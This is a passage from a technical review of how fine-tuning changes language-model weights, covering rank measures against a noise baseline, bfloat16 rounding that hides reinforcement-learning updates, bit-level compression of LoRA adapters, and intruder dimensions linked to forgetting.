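Another possibility, suggested by the difference between model families, is that Qwen had seen similar problems during pretraining. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility and cite earlier evidence for it. A model that has partly memorised a set of problems might need only a small update to answer them reliably. The rank-1 results on Llama show that reinforcement learning with a few million parameters does not depend on such familiarity. The results with a handful of parameters might depend on it, since they come almost entirely from Qwen.

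Extensive training on mathematical text is not enough to make a model improve much when only a few parameters are tuned. DeepSeek-Math-7B had such training, yet tuning up to four parameters raised its greedy accuracy on GSM8K by less than 3 points and lowered its sampled accuracy. It also solved only 6% of its training problems at the start, so it received few useful rewards. Qwen may have already seen the particular test problems, because both TinyLoRA studies used the same six tests, all of which are older than Qwen2.5, released in September 2024. Repeating the experiments on problems written after that date would show how much of Qwen's improvement from tuning a few parameters comes from having seen the questions before.

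## How large learned updates are, in rank and in bits

TinyLoRA and LoRA limit the update before training starts. Full fine-tuning sets no such limit, so the rank of its finished updates shows how many directions ordinary training uses. That rank is usually close to the maximum. But rank counts weak and strong directions equally, so updates with the same high rank can be very different.

### Three ways to count directions

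Nearly every update from full fine-tuning has full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use less strict measures of rank. For example, an update might have singular values of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5.

The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least a set fraction, often 1%, of the largest. All five values here are above 0.1, so the count is 5. With a 10% threshold, it would be 4.

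The entropy effective rank turns the singular values into shares of their sum, $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{eRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big)$$

The five singular values sum to 17.5, and their shares of that sum are 0.571, 0.229, 0.114, 0.057 and 0.029. The effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, is 3.2. It would be 5 if all five singular values were equal and 1 if only one were nonzero.

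The stable rank is the total squared strength divided by that of the strongest direction:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{100 + 16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25}{100} \approx 1.2$$

The same update therefore has 5, 3.2 or 1.2 directions, depending on the measure. The threshold count is the number of directions that training changed at all, and the stable rank measures how much the strongest direction dominates.

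### Comparing updates with noise

These numbers are hard to interpret without a reference point, and a natural one is a matrix of random noise, which has no structure. If an $n \times n$ matrix has independent normal entries with variance 1, its squared entries add up to about $n^2$, and its largest singular value is about $2\sqrt{n}$. Its stable rank is therefore about $n^2/(4n) = n/4$, so even noise reaches only a quarter of the maximum, $n$. The fraction is higher for matrices that are not square.

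*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) makes this comparison for several full fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the highest possible rank, averaged over 168 weight matrices. The noise row uses the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

| Matrix | Threshold count (1%) | Entropy effective rank | Stable rank |
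|---|---|---|---|
| Update from SFT on instructions | 97.3% | 81.6% | 9.7% |
| Update from Wikipedia text | 97.2% | 81.0% | 9.3% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 81.7% | 9.4% |
| Update from scrambled Wikipedia text | 94.1% | 74.5% | 4.2% |
| Update from preference training | 96.6% | 81.0% | 5.3% |
| The same, with half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 81.1% | 5.5% |
| Base weights | 97.6% | 84.6% | 17.8% |
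| Random noise | 99.6% | 92.8% | 43.6% |

The SFT update has almost the same threshold count as noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the total squared strength, against 0.6% in noise, yet 54% of the directions are needed to account for 90% of the total. Full fine-tuning thus produces a few strong directions and many weak ones. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 released pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights.

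The weakest part of the tail seems to have very little effect. Altaf deleted the weakest 17% of the directions in Alibaba's post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B. These directions held 1.1% of the update's squared strength, and deleting them did not measurably change accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. Deleting a much larger part of the tail, which held 59% of the squared strength, lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 59.3%.

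### Different training, similar shape

If the concentration of an update reflects what a model has learned, it should differ between kinds of training data. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuning on instructions, encyclopaedia articles and Python code produced updates with nearly identical concentration. In SmolLM2-360M, another small model, concentration differed across the three, but instructions fell between the other two.

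The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia documents after Altaf scrambled the word order within each one, which left only the word frequencies to learn. The update's strongest direction held 9% of its squared strength in the Qwen model and 21% in SmolLM2. The extra concentration remains unexplained. This update may mainly push the model towards common words, but the strongest directions of the SFT and code updates did that too.

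Altaf found an equally odd result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that shows the model two answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In a control run, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the 10,000 pairs, so the labels contained no consistent preference. The model trained on real labels favoured the better answer in 65% of new pairs, and the control did so in 51%, which is chance. Yet their updates had the same shape and similar directions. The two updates overlapped by 0.27, compared with 0.28 for two runs with real labels, on a scale where 1 means that the 16 strongest directions span the same space and random directions score about 0.04.

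The experiment used a single small model that learned the preferences only moderately well, and half of the control's labels were still correct. Even so, it shows that an update's rank and strongest directions can be nearly the same whether or not the model learns a preference.

In supervised training, an update's directions carry more information about the data than its shape does. Two SFT runs on different instruction samples overlapped by 0.32, while SFT overlapped with the Wikipedia and code runs by 0.20 to 0.22.

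In a more drastic test, Altaf added an update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with exactly the same singular values as Alibaba's post-training update but random directions. The base model solves 59.5% of GSM8K problems. The real update turns it into an assistant that solves 64.5%, while the random one reduces its accuracy to 5.8%. Every rank measure is identical for the two updates because rank measures depend only on singular values, so no such measure can determine what an update does to a model's behaviour.

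Measures of the whole weight matrix are even less informative. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the entropy effective rank of the weights. In Qwen3-0.6B, the post-training update changes this rank by 0.13%. Random noise of the same size changes it by only 0.5%, yet cuts GSM8K accuracy to between 4% and 5%.

The difference between two unrelated models can have nearly the same stable rank as a fine-tuning update. The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented language model, was not fine-tuned from the main released base version, and the two sets of weights had a cosine similarity of zero. Their difference still had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% of the true SFT update.

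### What 16-bit rounding hides

Most language models store each weight in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Between 0.0156 and 0.0313, the gap is 0.000122. A stored weight near 0.02 therefore has to move by about 0.00006 before it rounds to a new value.

Reinforcement learning often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, and under Adam each weight moves by roughly that much per step. This is a twentieth of the change needed for a weight near 0.02 to round to the next 16-bit value. If the software keeps only the 16-bit weight, it rounds away every step. Most training software also keeps a 32-bit copy, in which small steps add up, so the 16-bit value changes after about 20 steps in the same direction. Smaller weights change sooner because neighboring 16-bit values are closer together.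 Near 0.0005 the gap is only about 0.000004, so a single step can be enough.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how much rounding hides weight updates in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change. Based only on the sizes of the weights and steps, 95 to 98% should stay the same. Supervised training typically uses higher learning rates, so rounding hides fewer of its updates. In these reinforcement learning runs, learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

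Rounding affects how to interpret the results of *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared released models before and after training with reinforcement learning or preferences. While supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15% of the weights effectively unchanged, this training left 68.5 to 96% unchanged. The changes it did make were spread over nearly all the matrices, and in the four models for which the paper reports rank, the updates had 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

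An update can be both sparse and full-rank. If training changes every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else, it changes only one in 4,096 entries, but the update has rank 4,096. A sparse update is therefore not necessarily low-rank, which is what small means in LoRA, and a low-rank adapter cannot generally reproduce it.

The share of unchanged weights depends on the definition of "unchanged". Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, 80.8% of one mathematics model's weights were unchanged, but a tolerance a thousand times stricter gave 52.5%. For another model, the two tolerances gave almost the same result (68.5% and 68.1%). *The Path Not Taken* points out that a fixed tolerance fails for very small weights, because it counts 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal even though one is twice the other and they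 are 134 representable steps apart.

*The Path Not Taken* tested whether the stored values were exactly equal and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged, but the difference was less clear than the first figures suggested. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise finds that RLVR changes fewer 16-bit weights than SFT regardless of the reinforcement learning algorithm, and that the number of changed weights grows as training continues.

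Most of the unchanged weights probably received updates that were too small to change their stored values. *The Path Not Taken* reports that the sparsity largely disappeared at a higher learning rate. It also cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage.

They still think that reinforcement learning tends to change weights in particular places and that rounding only makes this tendency visible. Five runs from one base model, on different data, changed similar sets of weights. In a typical pair of runs, about 58% of the weights that either run changed were changed by both, compared with roughly 44% expected by chance. The researchers then rotated or reordered parts of some layers without changing the model's output. In those layers, the overlap between a run from the modified model and an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance.

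This is good evidence that the base weights influence where changes appear, but it does not show whether training concentrates changes there or rounding removes them elsewhere. Rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, and changes to small entries are the ones that survive rounding. Rounding alone could therefore produce both the original overlap and its disappearance after rotation.

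Sparsity also depends on whose text the model learns from. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on correct answers that the model had written itself, 91% of the weights stayed unchanged. Preference training on text unlike the model's own left only 7 to 8% unchanged. So the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT may come largely from how closely the training text resembles the model's own. The TinyLoRA experiments did not rule this out either. However, some of these models came from different developers, and their training recipes differ in other ways.

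Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted models did as well as the originals or better, for example 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500. This shows that updating the other weights was unnecessary, but the researchers used a complete earlier run to choose which weights to train. The restricted and original models ended with the same weights to within 0.0001. That is a loose standard because, at the learning rate of 0.0000005 used in these runs, a weight would need about 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

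Rounding can also inflate the measured rank, because rounding errors resemble noise, which has nearly full rank. Altaf examined the training stages of OLMo 2 1B, where SFT moves the weights by 9.8% of their overall size and the later stages move them by less than half a percent. In the reinforcement learning stage, 52% of the update's entries are exactly zero, and only 3% of its singular values exceed the largest produced by simulated rounding. The threshold count still puts this update at 92% of full rank. Altaf did not test the models that Mukherjee and colleagues used, so it is unclear how much of their 99% reflects learning.

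### The smallest file that keeps the gain

Rank says nothing about how precisely one needs to store an update. David and colleagues measured this by compressing finished LoRA adapters. Let $L_0$ be the base model's loss on new examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the loss with the uncompressed adapter, and $L_r$ the loss after compression to $r$ bits per trained number. The share of the gain that survives is

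$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}$$

and the behavioural rate is the smallest $r$ they could find that keeps at least 90%. If fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.60, for example, the compressed adapter has to reach 0.64.

The main method stores the adapter at one bit per number by keeping only the sign of each entry and a scale for each row. To go below one bit per number, it drops some of the adapter's rank-1 pieces and stores the rest at one bit. The rate includes everything needed to unpack the file except the base model and the decoding program.

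The result depends on the compression method and the adapter, so the behavioural rate is only an upper limit on what a skill requires. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 40 million trained parameters. At 0.41 bits each, they take up about 2 million bytes, while TinyLoRA's 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Training a tiny adapter is a different problem from compressing a large one after training, because the training has to find a good update among far fewer possibilities.

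A compressed adapter can be closer to the original in its numbers and still perform much worse. David and colleagues found this with Mistral-7B trained on mathematics. At about one bit per number, a method designed to minimise the error in the weights had a relative error of 0.54 but kept only 3% of the gain on GSM8K. Simple uniform coding had a slightly higher error of 0.56 and kept 86% of the gain.

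The error-minimising method had saved space by deleting whole rows with small entries, and some of those rows mattered a great deal. When the researchers prevented it from deleting rows, it also kept 86%. The loss near a good solution is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so two errors of equal size can do very different amounts of damage. Storing the update more coarsely did the most harm in the last third of the network, although the update was about equally large at every depth.

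### What determines the rate

More varied training data raises the behavioural rate. With the amount of training fixed, the rate rose as David and colleagues increased the number of distinct mathematics examples from 2,000 to 32,000. It also tended to rise when they kept the number of examples at 8,000 but derived them from more source problems. Training for 16 times as many steps on the same examples lowered the rate.

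However, the amount of information in the data does not determine the rate. In an artificial task where the model had to learn labels generated from a known number of random bits, between 4 and 512, the rate did not consistently rise with the number of bits.

The number of bits needed depends heavily on the base model. Keeping 90% of the gain from the same mathematics data took 0.41 bits per number on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the same model with extra mathematical training. Because the two models have the same architecture, the file for the Math version is two and a half times as large. Of three datasets, one for labelling figures in financial reports needed the fewest bits per number on six of seven base models. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, on which mathematics needed fewer.

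David and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict the rate before any training. For each training example, they computed the gradient $g_i$ of the loss at the base model, which shows how that example would change the weights. They averaged the products $g_i g_i^\top$ into a matrix $J$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and summarised it as

$$\log\det(I + \alpha J) = \sum_j \log(1 + \alpha\lambda_j)$$

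where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The result is large when the examples call for big changes in many different directions.

Across 24 training sets, the rank correlation between this log-determinant and the behavioural rate was 0.92 on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B, the two models on which the researchers developed the statistic. They then tested new cases using three other summaries of the gradients, which the appendix shows they had fixed in advance. These failed, with correlations of −0.4 for Qwen3-8B, −0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-7B on new datasets. The log-determinant, scored afterwards, gave 0.4, −0.5 and 0.7 in the same cases. Each case had only four or five datasets, so these correlations are imprecise, but they give no reason to trust the method on a new model.

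Part of the problem is that $J$ leaves out the signs of the gradients. $J$ is the same whether every example pushes a weight by +1 or half push by +1 and half by −1, but training will move the weight in the first case, while the pushes cancel in the second.

Once an adapter exists, a simpler test works much better. Let $\alpha_{90}$ be the smallest fraction of its original size to which the whole update can be scaled while keeping 90% of the gain, and let $\gamma$ be the fraction of the update's strength that remains after one-bit coding. Keeping a share $p$ of the adapter's rank-1 pieces at one bit takes about $p$ bits per number and acts much like scaling the update by $p\gamma$, so keeping 90% of the gain should take about $\alpha_{90}/\gamma$ bits per number. For example, an update with $\alpha_{90} = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.8$ should need 0.5 bits per number. On 42 adapters for five models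 that were not used to devise the rule, the typical error was 0.068 bits. David and colleagues had already measured those rates when they formulated the rule, so it still needs a test on new adapters.

Some updates work better when scaled down. Altaf multiplied Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update by about 0.75, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. A similar reduction lowered accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 25.9% to 22.9%, but this difference was within the margin of error.

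### Repairing a damaged adapter by compressing it

Compressing an adapter can also reverse damage done by its training. David and colleagues trained adapters on mathematics problems that had correct final answers but reasoning taken from other problems. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then dropped half of the adapter's rank-1 components and stored the rest at one bit. Without further training, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the base model and close to the 83.2% of an adapter trained on correct reasoning.

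The repair is less complete in smaller models. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models on 500 GSM8K problems when the update is compressed further, keeping only its strongest singular direction at one bit.

| Model size | Base model | Corrupted adapter | Corrupted, then compressed | Clean adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.0% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 67.6% |
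| 3 billion | 60.4% | 17.4% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| 7 billion | 75.6% | 22.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

In the smallest model, compression removes the damage but recovers almost none of what clean data would have taught.

An obvious explanation is that the harm sits in a few directions, which compression deletes. Experiments with full-precision adapters partly support this, since groups of directions that included the strongest ones tended to do worse than groups that left them out. But the controls on the 7-billion-weight model, averaged over three runs, do not fit a simple division into good and bad directions:

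| What remains of the corrupted update | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 16 directions at 16 bits | 23.8% |
| All 16 directions at 1 bit | 65.1% |
| All except the strongest, at 16 bits | 30.9% |
| The strongest direction at 16 bits | 42.8% |
| The strongest direction at 1 bit | 83.2% |
| A random rank-1 projection at 16 bits | 80.1% |

Deleting the strongest direction from the update barely helps, while keeping only that direction, coded at one bit, gives the best result. The strength of the update must therefore matter as well as its direction. If an update helps at first but overshoots, applying a fraction $\alpha$ of it changes performance by roughly $b\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}c\alpha^2$. With $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, a quarter of the update gains 0.125, while the full update loses 1. One-bit coding shrinks the update, and scaling down the strongest direction at full precision recovered most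 of the same accuracy.

Shrinkage does not fully explain the benefit of compression, because at equal size the one-bit version still did slightly better than the full-precision one. The rank available during training also mattered, for reasons nobody has explained. When David and colleagues compressed all adapters to one direction at one bit, those trained at rank 1 reached about 60%, while those trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached 78 to 81%, so training with extra directions had improved the one that remained. They damaged these adapters on purpose and have not tested whether compression also repairs errors caused by ordinary flawed data.

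They also report that the repaired adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy on a group of other, harder mathematics tests, while the clean adapter kept only 44%. Much of that gap probably comes from the answer format. On multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, the clean adapter scored 1.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had only 32 tokens in which to name a letter, and an adapter trained to write out its reasoning would often reach that limit before answering. On MATH-500, which allowed 1,024 tokens, the base model scored 58.5%, the repaired adapter 59.0% and the clean one 49.5%.

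## How low-rank and full fine-tuning leave different weights

Rank and size in bits describe only the update, but a model computes with the sum of the update and the base weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore compared the singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrices with those of the base matrices, mainly in models trained to about the same accuracy with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

### Matching old directions with new ones

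Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are, and is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. After full fine-tuning, the strongest direction of the new matrix was usually close to the strongest direction of the base matrix, the second to the second, and so on, with similar singular values. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the base matrix's directions, and the old directions ranked lower.

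Shuttleworth and colleagues call such a newcomer an intruder dimension. A singular direction $y$ of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i |\cos(y, x_i)| < \epsilon$$

where the $x_i$ are all the singular directions of the base matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold, often 0.5. The formula takes absolute values because the sign of a singular direction is arbitrary. To count the intruders in a model:

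1. Compute the SVD of the base matrix and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the $k$ strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten.
3. Compare each one with every output direction of the base matrix, and count it if all the similarities are below $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat for every weight matrix and add up the counts.

The base directions together span the whole space, so it may seem odd that a direction can be unlike all of them. Take 100 base directions at right angles, each of length 1, and mix them equally:

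$$v = \tfrac{1}{10}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{100})$$

This $v$ also has length 1, and its similarity to each base direction is 0.1. Suppose that the base matrix stretches its directions by factors between 1 and 2, with each output pointing the same way as its input, and that an update adds $20\,vv^\top$. The strongest direction of the sum then lies almost exactly along $v$, with a singular value of about 21.5. Its similarity to every base direction is still about 0.1, so it counts as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. In 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the base directions has a similarity of only 1/64, or 0.016, to each. So an intruder can consist entirely of old directions, combined in a particular mixture that the matrix now stretches strongly.

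### Where intruders appear

The matched comparison used RoBERTa-Base and six classification tasks. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and LoRA between 86.8% and 87.4%, depending on the rank. LoRA consistently produced intruders among the ten strongest directions at ranks up to 16, but few or none at rank 64. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with $\epsilon$ between 0.6 and 0.9, where directions more easily count as intruders.

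For larger models, Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama-2-7B checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues' study. LoRA models trained on mathematics had intruder dimensions even at rank 256. A model trained at rank 2,048, half the maximum for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned one.

After training on code, the fully fine-tuned model also had intruders at the higher values of $\epsilon$. It had fewer than the LoRA models among the ten strongest directions, but the two methods produced similar numbers across all the directions in each matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that code differs more from the pretraining text than the other tasks do, so full fine-tuning has to change the weights more.

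The number of intruders depended strongly on the training settings. Raising the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter on MNLI produced more intruders, while test accuracy after five passes through the data stayed about the same. More training data also produced more intruders at rank 8. Five random seeds gave nearly identical counts.

The learned weights also depended on the scaling constant $\alpha$, which was set to $2r$ in most of the experiments. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8 instead, adapters of every rank had intruders, and the update from a rank-768 adapter never had an entropy effective rank above 100, compared with an average of about 300 with $\alpha = 2r$. Task accuracy was about the same in both cases.

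LoRA may produce intruders partly because it learns a product of two matrices. If training doubles the strength of one direction in both $B$ and $A$, that direction becomes four times as strong in $BA$, which widens the gap between strong and weak directions. When Shuttleworth and colleagues gave $A$ equal singular values, froze it and trained only $B$, they found far fewer intruders among the strongest directions.

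### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on text similar to its pretraining data. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate with task accuracy at a statistically significant level in either model (−0.34 and −0.32).

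The RoBERTa correlation doesn't settle whether intruders cause forgetting, because it comes from checkpoints of rank-8 adapters trained on one task at different learning rates. A higher learning rate makes the whole update larger, which could by itself increase both intruders and forgetting.

To test for causation, the researchers changed the strength of the intruders after training. For the strongest intruder in a matrix, with output direction $u$, input direction $v$ and singular value $\sigma$, they set

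$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\, u v^\top$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder, and $\lambda = 0.3$ leaves it with 30% of its strength. Matrices without intruders stay unchanged. The table gives relative changes, so a 33.3% drop in forgetting means the rise in pretraining loss shrank by a third.

| Model and training data | LoRA rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
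|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa-Base, MNLI | 1 | 0.3 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.5 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | 0.3 | −1.6% | −37.5% |

In the rank-256 mathematics model, shrinking the intruders reduced forgetting by a third with almost no loss of task accuracy. At rank 16, the same change reduced task accuracy by 15%. An adapter with few directions probably keeps more of what it has learned in each of them, so weakening the strongest one does more harm. With moderate shrinking ($\lambda = 0.7$), no model lost more than 2.7% of its accuracy.

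In RoBERTa, the researchers also increased the strength of the intruder dimensions by 50%. Forgetting rose considerably while task accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the intruder dimensions were already stronger than the task needed. When the researchers shrank a neighbouring direction that came from the base matrix, forgetting increased and accuracy fell faster than when they shrank an intruder dimension.

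These results show that the intruders contribute to forgetting, but not that they contribute more than other parts of the update. Shrinking an intruder mostly moves the weights back towards the base model, while shrinking a base direction moves them further away, so the second experiment is not a fair control for the first. A better control would shrink a different part of the update by the same amount.

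Full fine-tuning also causes forgetting but produces hardly any intruder dimensions, so forgetting must have other causes too. In the 2024 version of the study, RoBERTa models trained with LoRA at ranks 8 and 64 forgot less of the pretraining text than fully fine-tuned models of equal accuracy, while models trained at ranks 1 and 768 forgot more. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute the greater forgetting to intruder dimensions at rank 1 and to overfitting at rank 768. The 2025 revision stresses that the forgetting LoRA causes is concentrated in the intruder dimensions.

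### Six tasks in sequence

LoRA tends to forget less than full fine-tuning, but it can forget more when a model learns several tasks in turn. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, starting with MNLI and ending with a fact-checking task. After each task, they merged the adapter into the weights and started a new adapter. To test the model on an earlier task, they retrained only that task's output layer, so the score measured how useful the rest of the model still was for it.

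LoRA matched full fine-tuning right after training on each task, but at low ranks it then forgot more of what it had learned. At rank 1, accuracy on each of the first three tasks eventually fell below that of the pretrained model. Higher ranks forgot less and behaved more like full fine-tuning. By the end of the sequence, they had retained more accuracy on MNLI than full fine-tuning had. With $\alpha$ fixed at 8, accuracy on the first two tasks fell below that of the pretrained model at every rank.

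Intruders also accumulated from task to task, while full fine-tuning preserved most of the base model's singular directions. The rank limit applies to each adapter separately, so six merged rank-1 adapters can produce an update of rank 6, and each can add its own strong direction. The results in *VeFA* (2025) are consistent with this explanation. It found intruders in RoBERTa-Large, and three of its six tasks had more than the others, probably because training on those three started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI.

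*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite result for BERT-Base. Over five runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower, at 59.5% against 64.5%. Since LoRA forgot almost nothing, it must have learned the tasks less well. The two experiments therefore measure different things, because only the one with RoBERTa compares models that had learned equally well.

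Such experiments may also disagree because of how long the model trains on the first task before switching to the second. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) theoretically analyses a small network that learns two artificial tasks in turn. LoRA protects the first task only if the network switches tasks before its units have specialised in the first task's features. After that, LoRA reuses the specialised units for the new task and forgets as much as full fine-tuning. This would explain the disagreement only if larger models behave in the same way.

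### How strong an update has to be

A LoRA update always adds some new direction, but a weak direction does not become an intruder because the much stronger base directions absorb it. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) derived a formula for the strength at which an intruder appears in a given matrix.

Consider the simplest update, $\tau u v^\top$, which has a single direction of strength $\tau$. Whether it produces a new singular value $\lambda$ above all the old ones depends on how far $u$ and $v$ lie along each base direction. An exact equation describes this, but it requires knowing $u$ and $v$. Xie and Alanwar simplify it by assuming that both are random. Each then overlaps about equally with every base direction, and the terms with random signs cancel on average. For a square matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_p$, the equation becomes

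$$\varphi(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\tau}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{z}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

Above $\sigma_1$, the function $\varphi$ falls steadily towards zero. A strong update makes $1/\tau$ small, so the solution lies far above the old singular values. For a weak update, $1/\tau$ is large, and the only solution is so close to $\sigma_1$ that no separate direction emerges. The critical strength is therefore

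$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{\varphi(z_0)}$$

where $z_0$ is a point slightly above $\sigma_1$. If the matrix is rectangular and its shorter side is a fraction $c$ of its longer side, the formula becomes

$$\tau^* = \Big[\varphi(z_0)\Big(c\,\varphi(z_0) + \frac{1-c}{z_0}\Big)\Big]^{-1/2}$$

Computing $\tau^*$ takes only the singular values of the base matrix.

For a large square matrix of random noise whose largest singular value is 2, $\varphi$ equals 1 just above that value, so the critical strength is 1. An update of strength 0.5 adds no singular value above 2, while one of strength 2 creates a new singular value of 2.5. Shuttleworth and colleagues had given a rougher condition, that a random direction becomes an intruder once it is stronger than the largest base singular value. Here that would put the threshold at 2, twice the correct value.

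For a trained adapter, the strongest direction of the update has strength $\frac{\alpha}{r}\sigma_1(BA)$. If an engineer multiplies the whole update by $s$, the first intruder should appear at

$$s^* = \frac{\tau^*}{\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

An $s^*$ of 2 means the adapter could be twice as strong before it created an intruder, while an $s^*$ below 1 means it already creates one at its normal strength.

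The formula has no fitted constants, but it requires choosing a $z_0$ above $\sigma_1$, because $\varphi$ becomes infinite at $\sigma_1$. Xie and Alanwar varied the relative distance between $z_0$ and $\sigma_1$ from 0.01% to 3%, which typically changed $\tau^*$ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five main language models. The formula therefore predicts the scale of the threshold better than its exact position.

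### Tests on trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters for seven base models, mostly on mathematics. They scaled each update up and down in 25 steps and recorded the scale at which the first intruder appeared in each matrix, for 9,840 scans in total. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases, above the 70% they had set in advance as the passing mark. Within each adapter, the rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds across matrices averaged 0.66.

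Thresholds within one adapter tend to be similar, so the 82% is less impressive than it sounds. Giving every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold scores 83%, although this requires running the scans first. The rougher condition from Shuttleworth and colleagues scores 71% and ranks the matrices slightly better, with a correlation of 0.72. Stronger evidence is that, given one matrix with an intruder at normal strength and one without, the formula ranked them correctly about 89% of the time.

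The formula did about as well on six adapters by other developers, with 81% of predictions within a factor of two. A variant that averages two estimates of where the top of the spectrum lies raised this to 99.7%. Xie and Alanwar chose the variant after seeing the results for their own adapters, but they did not use the outside adapters to choose it.

Intruders typically appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted, partly because trained directions are not random and partly because an adapter has several strong directions, any of which may cross the threshold first. Accounting for both effects raised the typical ratio of measured to predicted threshold from 0.80 to 0.95.

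The formula also explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data as the adapters. The updates spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions per matrix, and the strongest new direction typically reached only 0.5% to 0.8% of the critical strength.

Forgetting began near the threshold too. Xie and Alanwar measured it by perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) on Wikipedia text. For 16 adapters, perplexity reached 1.5 times that of the base model at a strength between 0.8 and 2.3 times the adapter's median intruder threshold, and the two strengths had a rank correlation of 0.86. A rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B was already past its threshold at normal strength, where perplexity was 9.7. At double strength, perplexity was 9,092.

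One experiment was designed to separate the effect of crossing the threshold from that of a large update. Strengthening the Mistral adapter only in matrices that the formula placed above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. Adding an update of the same total size to the other matrices raised it to just 39. The contrast was much weaker in Qwen and Llama, where the damage differed by a factor of about 1.5. In these two models, most of the forgetting at a given update size does not depend on which matrices are above the threshold.

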